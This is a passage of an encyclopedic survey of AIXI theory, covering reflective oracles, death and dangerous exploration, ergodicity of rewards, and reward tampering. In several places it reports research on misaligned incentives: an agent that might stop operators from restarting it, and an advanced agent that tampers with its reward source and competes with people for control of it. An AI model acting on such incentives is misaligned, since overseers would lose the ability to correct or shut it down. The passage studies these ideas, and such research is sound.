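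With a suitable prior, all the players are computable in the limit, and the same strategies work for every computable game.

### Objections to reflective oracles

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepted that the 2016 result showed the grain of truth problem to be solvable, but doubted that reflective oracles would lead to a full solution. Her first objection was that there are many reflective oracles, while the theorems require all players to use the same one. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road every day, and both receive 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they don't. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Some oracles lead both drivers to keep left, and others lead both to keep right. A driver who relies on the first kind will collide with one who relies on the second.

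Drivers who learn from experience might soon correct the mistake in such a simple game. But the convergence theorems no longer apply to them, because a strategy that uses one oracle may not be computable with another. Kosoy argued that a shared oracle selects an equilibrium for every possible game in advance. Real agents would have to agree in some other way, perhaps by negotiation.

Wyeth and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify assuming a shared oracle. They speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind. They also leave open how the class of strategies depends on the choice of oracle. Kosoy's first objection therefore still holds for agents built separately by different people.

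Her second objection was that games with other agents are only one case in which the world is more complex than the agent. She thought a good theory should handle all such cases, and she could not see which physical environments, apart from those with other agents, would reward reasoning with a reflective oracle. The later paper partly answers this with an agent that uses the oracle to predict its own future actions. Because a single agent has a single oracle, her first objection no longer applies in this case. But this use of the oracle doesn't help an agent deal with other things that are too complex for it to simulate, such as weather.

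Kosoy proposed handling such cases with hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis might specify that the second of two bits always differs from the first, without giving a probability for either. An agent could then use a regularity in another agent's behaviour without simulating that agent.

The third objection was that reflective oracles are not computable, while real agents have strict limits on time and memory. Kosoy thought this was the least serious of the three, because someone could plausibly construct a bounded version. Wyeth and colleagues show that their players are computable in the limit, but give no bound on how long a useful approximation would take.

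### Equilibria that are bad for every player

Even where these theorems apply, they don't show that the players do well. An equilibrium only guarantees that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and some other outcome may be better for every player.

Suppose two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma both use a discount factor of 0.9. Each is 95% sure that the other will cooperate in the first round and defect in every later one, and spreads the remaining 5% over the other strategies on the short list. Since each expects the other to defect from the second round onwards, neither has much to gain from cooperating in the first, and both defect in every round.

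Both priors contained a grain of truth, because the remaining 5% included the strategy of defecting from the start. Both players now predict each other perfectly and are in an exact Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better against an opponent who always defects. Each receives 0.25 per round, although both could have had 0.75. With more trusting priors, the same two players would have cooperated forever, which would also have been an equilibrium.

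Two of the agents that Fallenstein and colleagues define will both defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even if they share an oracle and run the same program. They follow causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. Neither player's choice affects the other's, and defecting gives a payoff 0.25 higher whatever the other player does. Agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what a similar agent will do can reach a different result.

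## Death and dangerous exploration (2016–2025)

The convergence results for single and multiple agents apply to agents that act forever, but a real agent may not last that long. AIXI's definition already allows for this, because the probabilities it assigns to the next percept can add up to less than 1.

### Missing probability as death

The shortfall comes from programs that stop producing output, which no algorithm can reliably remove from AIXI's list. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to read the missing probability as the agent's estimate that it is about to die. In an environment ν, after a history *h* and an action *a*, the chance of death is

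$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

If the only two possible percepts have probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, there is a 0.1 probability that no percept arrives, which is defined as the agent's death. A policy chooses each action in response to a history that ends with a percept, so an agent that receives none never acts again. This definition can represent any pattern of risk over time, because for every sequence of death probabilities there is a semimeasure whose percept probabilities at each step fall short of 1 by exactly those amounts.

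A more familiar model treats death as a state that the agent cannot leave. Martin and colleagues proved that the two models give every policy the same value if the death state gives a reward of 0 at every step. A policy's value is the sum of its possible rewards weighted by their probabilities, and in both models death adds nothing to that sum. AIXI therefore acts as if death were worth 0, although its definition doesn't specify that value.

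### How a shift in rewards changes the choice

Rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, which makes death worth the same as the worst possible life. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either go on living, for a reward of 0.2 per step, or take an action that kills it at once. Living is worth 0.2 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −0.8, but dying is still worth 0 because a dead agent receives no rewards, so the agent prefers to die.

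In most of reinforcement learning, this shift would not affect the agent's choice of policy, since it would lower the value of every policy by the same amount. Here, adding a constant *c* to every reward changes a policy's value by *c* times the share of the discounted future in which the agent expects to be alive. A positive *c* therefore makes staying alive more valuable, and a negative *c* makes it less valuable. The table adds a third option, a gamble with a 60% chance of a life with a reward of 0.5 per step and a 40% chance of immediate death.

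| Added to every reward | Die at once | Safe life (0.2 per step) | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Die at once |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Gamble |
| +1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Safe life |

Martin and colleagues proved the two extreme cases in general for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and at least one action has a value above zero, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Multiplying every reward by a positive number does not change this behaviour, because the rewards keep their signs. A designer can remove the dependence on sign by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

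Martin and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity might serve as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it improved itself into something dangerous. Unlike other tripwires, this one does not need a rule that a clever agent may get round, because the agent wants the outcome. They call the proposal tentative because an agent that seeks its own destruction is itself a hazard, and its designers would have to provide a safe way to carry it out. The definition of death creates another problem. If the operators restart the machine and it receives its next percept, the agent has not died, so it might have a reason to make sure that nobody can restart it.

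### Why survivors grow confident

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate its chance of dying. Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if the chance of death is zero after every history, and risky otherwise. In a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the chance that its next action will kill it approaches zero, even if the environment is risky.

Every risky environment has a safe twin, which gives the same percepts with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Each time the agent survives a real risk, the twin gains weight relative to the true environment, because the twin gave a higher probability to what happened. Only the agent's death could favour the risky environment, and the agent cannot update its beliefs after it dies.

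Suppose an agent initially gives equal weight to two environments: a risky one, which kills it with 1% probability at each step, and an otherwise identical safe one. The risky environment is the true one, and 1,000 copies of the agent start in it.

| Steps survived | Copies still alive | Weight on the risky environment | Estimated chance of dying at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.5% |
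| 100 | 366 | 27% | 0.27% |
| 500 | 7 | 0.7% | 0.007% |

The true chance of death stays at 1% per step, but the survivors have reasoned correctly from their prior. If another 1,000 copies had started in the safe environment, all of them would be alive after 100 steps and would make up 73% of all survivors. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only the living make observations.

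Their theorem about the limit is less informative than it looks, because if the risk of death is a constant 1% per step, the probability of living for ever is zero and no agent reaches the limit. A separate theorem shows that the beliefs of agents that are still alive drift, and it holds at every finite step.

The drift concerns only the actions the agent takes. In one example, an agent can stay where it is, which is always safe, or jump off a cliff, which is always fatal. AIXI never jumps. While it stays put, the true environment and its safe twin make identical predictions, so AIXI becomes sure that it will live for ever, but its belief that the cliff is dangerous does not weaken.

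These two effects can combine badly. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step and another gives 0.6 but may carry a 1% risk of death each time. With a discount factor of 0.99, always taking the second action is worth 0.6 if the risk is imaginary and about 0.3 if it is real. An agent that gives the risk a weight of 30% values this policy at 0.51 and adopts it. Each step it survives makes it more confident that the risk is imaginary. If the risk is real, the agent survives about 100 steps on average and dies without discovering its mistake. An agent that starts with a weight of 50% values the policy at 0.45 and never tries it, so even if the risk is imaginary, it still gives the risk a weight of 50% a million steps later.

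### Missing probability as ignorance

A program that falls into an endless loop stops making predictions, but the world it was predicting may carry on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) built an alternative on this distinction in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to extend AIXI to goals other than reward by assigning a utility to each possible history as a whole. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so Wyeth and Hutter had to decide what utility to assign to a history that breaks off.

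Interpreting the end of a history as death requires giving each unfinished history its own utility. Wyeth and Hutter instead treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. If a semimeasure assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 to the only two possible percepts, the true probability of the first could be anything from 0.7 to 0.8. The semimeasure then represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, called its core, each of which divides the missing 0.1 differently.

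An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for turning them into one value. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a form of average for probabilities that do not add up properly. For the semimeasures in question, it equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the core gives:

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{Core}(\nu)}\mathbb{E}_p[u]$$

The agent chooses the policy whose worst case is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a reward of 0 is possible, the worst outcome after a break is a reward of 0 for ever. The death reading assumes the same outcome, so Wyeth and Hutter recover AIXI's usual value function and the agent's choices stay the same.

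These results change if the lowest possible reward is not 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the worst continuation gives a reward of −1 per step. An action that produces no further percepts is then worth −1, which is worse than living on at −0.8 per step, so the agent goes on living. By the formula, a constant shift never alters such an agent's choices, because it moves the worst case by the same amount as every other outcome, so the proposed tripwire would not work on it.

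Wyeth and Hutter also describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 has a value of 1. On the death reading, always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3, because the agent's chance of receiving each reward halves with every step, starting at 1/2. On the ignorance reading, every step after the interaction ends counts as at least 1, the lower of the two rewards, and the value of always taking action 2 rises to 4/3.

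| Choice | Value of the safe option | Value of the other, if a break means death | Value of the other, if a break means ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live at 0.2 per step, or take an action with no further percepts | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with 1 subtracted from every reward | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Perilous environment | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

In the last case, always assuming the worst makes the agent bolder, because it considers the worst rewards that could follow but never the possibility that nothing follows. The agent has chosen badly if a break in the perilous environment means that the machine has been destroyed.

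The right reading depends on why the probability is missing. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a forum post about the paper, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the death reading. A program that loops for ever after step 1,000 contains no information about a robot's battery. The mixture also includes programs that stop exactly when the robot drives off a cliff, but it adds together the missing probability from both kinds of program. A third option, proposed by Solomonoff, is to ignore programs that have stopped predicting and rescale the rest, though there seems to be no uniquely correct way to do this.

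Wyeth and Hutter are equally cautious about their own rule, since ignorance alone does not require anyone to assume the worst. The rule's clearest advantage is that, under fairly mild conditions, a computer can approximate the Choquet value by estimates that only ever rise. The value under the death reading generally lacks this property when rewards can be negative. The known approximations to AIXI do not need the property, however. The extension to general goals also requires a continuity condition, because some goals have no best policy. For example, if an agent's only reward is 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t*, pressing it one step later is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

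### The theorem about exploration

However an agent values death, it must decide how much risk to take to learn. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the standard guarantee of successful learning requires too much risk. Their theorem concerns agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning they eventually act as well as any agent could from the position they are in.

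In the theorem, an event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For example, if a robot crosses a bridge every day, and driving at the railing for ten steps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending it into the river, the fall is accessible infinitely often. The theorem states that, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so.

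The proof begins with a lemma that such an agent must try everything. Suppose the robot rams the railing 50 times, gains nothing, and never does it again. Another computable environment is identical to the real one until the 51st attempt, then pays the maximum reward forever. The robot behaves the same way in both because it never makes the 51st attempt. In the second environment, it could get the maximum reward forever by ramming the railing once more, but it never does, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. The same argument applies to any finite number of attempts. To be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, the robot must therefore ram the railing infinitely often.

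If each attempt has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the robot, the robot's chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

The argument needs an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, which rules out a true environment where the agent's value approaches the maximum of 1. A robot that already received nearly perfect rewards would lose almost nothing by ignoring the railing, so it could stop exploring. The assumption still allows a perfect reward at infinitely many steps, as long as they do not fill nearly all of the agent's effective horizon. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, the best-known asymptotically optimal agents, explore so much that the conclusion holds for them even without this assumption.

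Agents that are only weakly asymptotically optimal, which may keep making mistakes but ever more rarely, are slightly better off. For them, the event must either happen or stop being regularly accessible. A robot that crosses the bridge once a day is still doomed, but one that crosses at ever longer intervals may survive.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave destruction undefined, since the theorem applies to any event. It might be the moment when all future rewards become 0, or whatever a particular person would recognise as the agent's destruction. They call the alternative, in which destruction becomes inaccessible, incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that a capable agent in the physical world could lose that ability only by losing many others. They compare this to mental hospitals, which treat even a pen as a means of self-harm.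 The formal result does not establish that the agent would lose these other abilities. Under that result, an agent that had made itself indestructible would also count as "incapacitated".

The theorem is general enough to also cover events that harm bystanders, such as the bridge collapsing while people are on it.

However, the result does not limit how long the danger can take to arrive. An asymptotically optimal agent can space its exploratory attempts so widely that it survives for a very long time. Its good performance is also guaranteed only eventually, and Leike points out that such an agent can be arbitrarily lazy for any finite period. A designer therefore cannot count on the benefits arriving before the danger.

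In a small experiment, Cohen and colleagues tested Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq on a ten-by-ten grid where each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every later step. A dispenser at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. All three agents explored until they fell into traps, which happened quickly. The published results average 20 runs from one random seed, though other seeds gave similar results. The agents used approximate planning that looked six steps ahead, and the experiment included no approximation of AIXI for comparison.

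### Why AIXI may escape

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it. Cohen and colleagues give an example of how AIXI can stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this switch never happens. The remaining 50% is spread over all possible switching steps, with half of it on the first.

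With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start, and switching to the other action if it fails, is worth 0.5875. Never trying it is worth 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent explores. If the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward has risen to 102/103, about 99%. Another trial is then worth at most 0.46, because it gives up a step's reward and will probably fail, so the agent never tries again.

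Cohen and colleagues think it can be reasonable to stop exploring. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out. He thought it very unlikely that he could fly and was not going to test it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful every day.

This doesn't make AIXI safe. It may take a fatal action on its first step because its prior makes the action look promising, as in the trap example, where changing the universal machine swapped the weights of Poor and Rich. It may also keep taking a dangerous action because it has survived so far. AIXI can avoid the theorem's conclusion only because it uses its prior to judge which risks are worth taking, and nothing guarantees that the prior is right about which ones are dangerous.

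### Optimality inside a trap

An agent in any trap, like the agent in hell, still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy does better from there. Aslanides concludes that asymptotic optimality is not a particularly good measure in general environments. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites this problem as one reason theorists usually assume that environments are ergodic.

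Regret counts losses from the first step, so it includes the loss from falling into a trap. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps when traps exist. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, yet it still dooms the agent.

Discounting complicates the comparison, because a trap may be the best choice for an impatient agent that knows its environment. Leike notes that even the optimal discounted policy can have regret that grows in proportion to time. With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards is worth as much as a steady 0.5, so the agent prefers it to a steady 0.4. Its regret then grows by 0.4 at every step.

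### Too little exploration or too much

Leike had already stated the dilemma in 2016, in a sentence he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." He reasoned that traps might contain hidden treasure, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all of them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter turned this into a theorem with explicit conditions. A Bayesian agent runs the opposite risk of exploring too little to correct the errors in its prior, as happened with the agents that had dogmatic priors.

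No intermediate amount of exploration solves the problem for all computable environments. If an agent gives up on a recurring option after any finite number of trials, there is an environment where the next trial would have brought a large reward. If it never gives up on any option, and one of them always carries a real chance of destroying it, it will eventually be destroyed. Exploring more slowly delays destruction, but it also delays the discovery of errors in the agent's prior.

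Leike considered asymptotic optimality the only non-trivial standard for general reinforcement learning that did not depend on the prior. If Cohen and colleagues are right that it is undesirable, the field has no accepted standard for an agent in an environment with traps. Their theorem rules out a guarantee of safe and competent behaviour across every computable world at once, but not such behaviour in a particular world. An agent can therefore avoid the dilemma if its designers know enough to exclude some worlds.

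Researchers usually do this by assuming that the environment is ergodic, so that every mistake can be reversed. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm built on this assumption may fail catastrophically when a mistake is irreversible, whereas most simplifying assumptions do less harm when they are wrong. For example, an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often performs only slightly worse under another. Other researchers restrict the agent to actions that will probably let it return to its present state, or let it explore in a simulation first. The first method needs a reliable estimate of what is reversible, and the second needs a simulator that already includes the dangers.

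Parents do something similar when they arrange a home so that a child may break an arm but is unlikely to break its neck. The child can then learn by trial and error until it can judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. Cohen is blunter in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would leave exploration to a person or some other trusted party, so the agent can learn only about the risks and opportunities that its mentor is willing to approach.

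## Whether expected reward misleads a single long-lived agent

Death and dangerous exploration are risks for agents that do not know their environment, but another criticism would apply to AIXI even if it knew its environment perfectly. Expected reward is an average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, but a single agent lives through only one of them. A policy can therefore have the highest expected reward because of a few enormous successes, even if it ruins nearly every agent that follows it.

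Critics express this by calling the rewards non-ergodic. The term invites confusion, because learning theorists usually apply it to environments.

### Ergodic environments and ergodic rewards

An ergodic environment is one without traps. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, define a separate property, reward ergodicity, for the stream of rewards that a fixed policy produces. Imagine infinitely many copies of an agent, all following the same policy. The average reward across the copies at step *t* is the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[r_t]$. The average over all the steps of one copy's endless run is its time average. The rewards are ergodic if, with probability 1, the two agree at every step:

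$$\mathbb{E}[r_t]=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}r_k\qquad\text{for every } t$$

A weaker version, asymptotic reward ergodicity, requires only that the expected reward approach the time average as *t* grows. A robot that always starts with a full battery may earn unusually high rewards in its first hour, so its rewards can meet the weaker condition but not the stricter one.

Rewards can be ergodic even when the environment is not. If every state gives a reward of 0.5, including the bottom of an inescapable pit, the two averages agree. Baumann and colleagues prove that an ergodic environment yields ergodic rewards if it has finitely many states and unchanging transition probabilities, and if each reward depends only on the latest action and change of state. If the policy can also lead from any state to any other without falling into a fixed cycle, the rewards are asymptotically ergodic.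 They are ergodic from the first step if the starting state is drawn from the policy's long-run distribution over states. The asymptotic result also allows some states that the agent can never revisit, as long as every run ends up in the same group of states.

*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023), gives a supposed exception in which a process jumps at random between a state with a reward of 1 and a state with a reward of −1. The total reward wanders further and further from zero, but the average reward per step still tends to zero, so these rewards are ergodic by the later theorem.

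Real exceptions arise when a reward depends on how much the agent has already collected, or when the environment keeps changing, perhaps because it contains other learning agents. They also arise when the environment has separate regions and chance decides which one the agent ends up in.

### The coin game

The distinction between the two averages comes from nineteenth-century physics. Boltzmann and Maxwell could not follow every molecule of a gas over time, so they averaged over an imaginary collection of gases, which is valid only under strict conditions. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2011) brought the question into economics through a lottery that Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $1 if that takes one toss, $2 if it takes two, $4 if it takes three and so on. Each possibility adds 50 cents to the expected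 payout, which is therefore infinite, yet few people would pay more than $10 for a ticket. To explain this, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people value money by its logarithm, so that every doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. Peters derives the same formula without assuming anything about what people value, by calculating how fast a player's wealth would grow over time.

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, illustrate the argument with a simpler game, which Baumann and colleagues later adapted for learning agents. The agent starts with 100 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads increases its wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%. Mean wealth rises by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over a long run wealth typically shrinks by about 5% a round. After two rounds, the four equally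 likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, with a mean of 110.25, but three of the four are below 100.

| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110.25 | 90 | 25% |
| 100 | about 13,000 | about 0.5 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about $10^{23}$ | about $10^{-21}$ | about 0.01% |

Suppose the agent may stake only a fraction *F* of its wealth. The mean then grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05*F* per round, so an agent that maximises expected wealth always stakes everything. The typical growth rate per round is

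$$g(F)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5F)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4F)$$

The typical growth rate is highest at *F* = 0.25, where wealth grows by about 0.6% a round, and negative for any stake above one half. The Kelly criterion, published in 1956, is the rule of choosing the stake that maximises this rate.

Baumann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a learning algorithm, which estimates expected reward from a limited number of games, would make the same mistake. They trained proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, on 100,000 games with its default settings, then ran the policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds. The median agent turned 100 into 0.00025. The policy still succeeded by the standard it was trained to meet, expected reward, because a few agents did very well. The mean was 115, and it rose to about 48,000 across a million runs.

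### The delivery robot

In the other main example from Baumann and colleagues (2026), a robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where somebody destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points a trip on average, and the safe route earns 80. A robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually, after which it earns nothing.

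The direct route looks better only because the figure of 89 is for a single trip by a working robot. Expected reward gives the right answer once it includes later trips. If each trip counts *g* times as much as the one before, always taking the direct route is worth 89.1/(1 − 0.99*g*) and always taking the safe route is worth 80/(1 − *g*). The safe route is worth more when *g* is above 9.1/9.9, or about 0.92.

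| Discount factor per trip | Always direct | Always safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 176 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 817 | 800 |
| 0.95 | 1,497 | 1,600 |
| 0.99 | 4,477 | 8,000 |

On each trip, the robot gains 9.1 points by going through the crowd but takes a 1% risk of losing all its future earnings. The risk is worth taking only if those earnings come to less than 910 points. A robot with a fixed number of trips would therefore use the safe route until 11 trips remain, then go through the crowd.

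The threshold is higher if the robot discounts by the time step and sets off again as soon as it returns, because the direct route then allows twice as many trips. The discount factor must exceed about 0.9992 per step for the safe route to have the higher expected return. But without discounting, the direct route's expected total over the robot's whole life is only 8,910 points, which the safe route passes on its 112th trip.

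The direct route's rewards even meet the definition of asymptotic ergodicity, since every run ends with the robot destroyed. Both averages tend to zero, and the expected reward correctly reflects the danger. The robot's mistake is to look only one trip ahead. In the coin game, looking further ahead doesn't help, because the expected total is highest for the largest stake however many rounds the agent counts. Discounting doesn't help either, because the discounted sum still increases with the stake whenever it is finite.

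### Bounded and discounted rewards

AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the coin game as Baumann and colleagues describe it cannot be its reward signal. Within that range, a future with a one-in-a-million probability can add at most a millionth to a policy's value, so rare outcomes can't dominate the average as they do in the coin game.

AIXI has a good reason to require bounded utilities, although Peters and Gell-Mann argue that decision theory has none. A program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight, but if rewards had no limit, its predicted reward could be far more than a thousand times larger. AIXI's sum over programs could then be infinite, for the same reason that the expected payoff of the St Petersburg lottery is infinite.

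The limit does not make AIXI cautious in every case. Suppose its reward is its wealth divided by a million, up to a limit of 1, and it looks ten rounds ahead. Starting from 100, it can reach at most about 5,800, far below the million at which the limit applies, so it stakes everything, as before. An agent with a long enough horizon would act differently, because staking everything leaves almost every copy with nothing, and the few rich copies, whose reward is limited, can no longer make up for the rest.

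Suppose an agent must make a single irreversible choice between a reward of 0.49 for ever and a coin toss that leads to a permanent reward of 1 or 0. AIXI tosses the coin because the expected reward of 0.5 is more than 0.49, although it then has an even chance of receiving 0 for ever. The rewards are not ergodic, but maximising the time average instead does not settle the choice, because the time average after the toss is 1 in some runs and 0 in others. Peters and Gell-Mann's method needs a gamble that repeats, and this one happens once. Baumann and colleagues add that nobody has yet worked out how discounting in reinforcement learning relates to ergodicity.

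### Transforming the reward

Baumann and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023 called an ergodicity transformation, a function of the total reward whose step-by-step changes have the same average over time as across runs. For the coin game, this function is the logarithm, because each toss changes the logarithm of wealth by an amount that doesn't depend on how rich the agent is. When the researchers rewarded PPO for increases in log wealth, the median agent finished with 5,645.

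In most tasks nobody knows the right function in advance, so they also devised a way to learn one. The method records a run, estimates how large the next change tends to be at each level of wealth, and builds a scale on which the changes are roughly the same size at every level. In the coin game the changes are proportional to wealth, so the scale is approximately logarithmic. PPO trained on it reached a median of 17,517. Similar training helped slightly with balancing a pole, and only the version with transformed rewards could control a robot arm after one of its links became longer. These two tests averaged only five runs each. The method needs a complete record of rewards before it can learn the function, and it ignores the state of the environment.

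In *Beyond expected value*, Sheng and Baumann (2025) keep the rewards unchanged but make the objective a weighted mix of expected reward and long-run growth rate. They show that the geometric mean measures this rate correctly when rewards multiply. For other cases, they take the *N*th root of the sum of the last *N* rewards. With *N* = 10, a sum of 1,024 counts only twice as much as a sum of 1, so the formula discourages gambling for large gains. Their theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover the destroyed robot.

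A third approach has the agent face the same choice many times within each training game. Huge wins become so rare in long games that the agent hardly ever sees one during training, and it learns to be careful. This would not work on AIXI, which calculates expected reward exactly and would include the wins however rare they were.

### Risk aversion as a matter of utility

Many economists reply that expected value is not the problem, because an agent that dislikes risk can maximise the expected value of a utility function that gives less weight to additional wealth. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, rejects maximising the geometric mean as a substitute for maximising expected utility. Samuelson (2011), in the reprinted essay *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, concedes that someone who maximises average log wealth will almost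 certainly beat him in a long enough game, but he would still rather act on his own taste for risk.

In *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, Toda (2023) compares the two approaches for an investor who divides savings between shares and a safe asset. They agree only if the investor's utility is logarithmic, which means a risk aversion of 1 on the usual scale. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 would hold half as many shares as one with logarithmic utility, and in the coin game would stake about an eighth of their wealth instead of a quarter. Toda admits that this comparison won't persuade anyone who rejects expected utility. He objects that the growth-rate school makes too few testable predictions, and he doubts that it can advise someone who earns, saves and spends over several years.

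Peters objects that a utility function is arbitrary unless something determines its shape, and he thinks the way wealth grows should determine it. Baumann and colleagues argue that this account suits machines better, because a machine has no psychology to explain its caution. But a machine's designer chooses its reward function and can make the machine as cautious as the task requires.

For AIXI, the two positions can lead to the same design. In the coin game, the change in log wealth is always between −0.51 and 0.41, so a designer can rescale it to lie between 0 and 1 and use it as the reward. The expected reward per round is then 0.500 for staking everything, 0.557 for staking nothing and 0.564 for staking a quarter. AIXI would stake a quarter, with no change to its equation. However, the designer has to know that the game multiplies wealth, and AIXI is meant to handle environments that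 nobody has described in advance.

### Whether non-ergodic systems can be modelled

In their essay *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from non-ergodicity, that artificial general intelligence is impossible. Standard guarantees in machine learning assume that the data a system receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems that never settle into a fixed distribution, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate and no one can model the whole.

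They do not discuss AIXI, whose theory assumes that the environment is computable but does not need the assumption they attack, that it is ergodic. Solomonoff's error bound holds for any sequence that a program generates, including one whose statistics change halfway through, because a single program can produce both halves. The coin game is non-ergodic, yet a program of a few lines describes it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith use the same game as an illustration and reply that it is too simple to represent real complex systems. Practical algorithms do not always need ergodicity either. Baumann and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Majeed and Hutter that Q-learning can converge in some processes that are neither ergodic nor Markov.

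Landgrebe and Smith also say that they do not consider the dynamics of complex systems uncomputable once known. They object that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions, which for a brain would involve about $10^{26}$ particles. AIXI doesn't need anyone to supply these, because its hypotheses already include every program. But the guarantee weakens as the shortest adequate program gets longer. If that program needed even one bit per particle, the bound would allow $10^{26}$ mistakes, too many to be useful. AIXI itself is not computable, so it can't serve as an example of a machine that succeeds.

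Landgrebe and Smith's argument is weakest where it moves from missing guarantees to impossibility. They are materialists who believe that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic situations without preparation. By their own account, at least one kind of physical system copes without a complete model of its surroundings, so they would need a separate reason why no machine could do the same.

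## Whether a reward maximiser takes over its own reward (2016–2026)

The coin game and the delivery robot involve agents whose reward signal is accurate. In 2011, Ring and Orseau used the delusion box to argue that a reward maximiser would falsify its signal once it was sure enough that it could. They did not explain how an agent that has to learn about the world would become sure. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that such an agent, if sufficiently advanced, would run an experiment to find out where its reward comes from, learn that it can control the source, and then compete with people to keep that control.

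### The box and the camera

Their main example sets aside the usual difficulty of measuring what people want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can write a complete model of the real world for the agent, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

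In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses that fit everything the agent has seen. Under the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, while under the proximal model, it is the number the camera records. The two numbers match as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, so under Bayes's rule, no amount of ordinary experience changes the relative weights the prior gave the two models.

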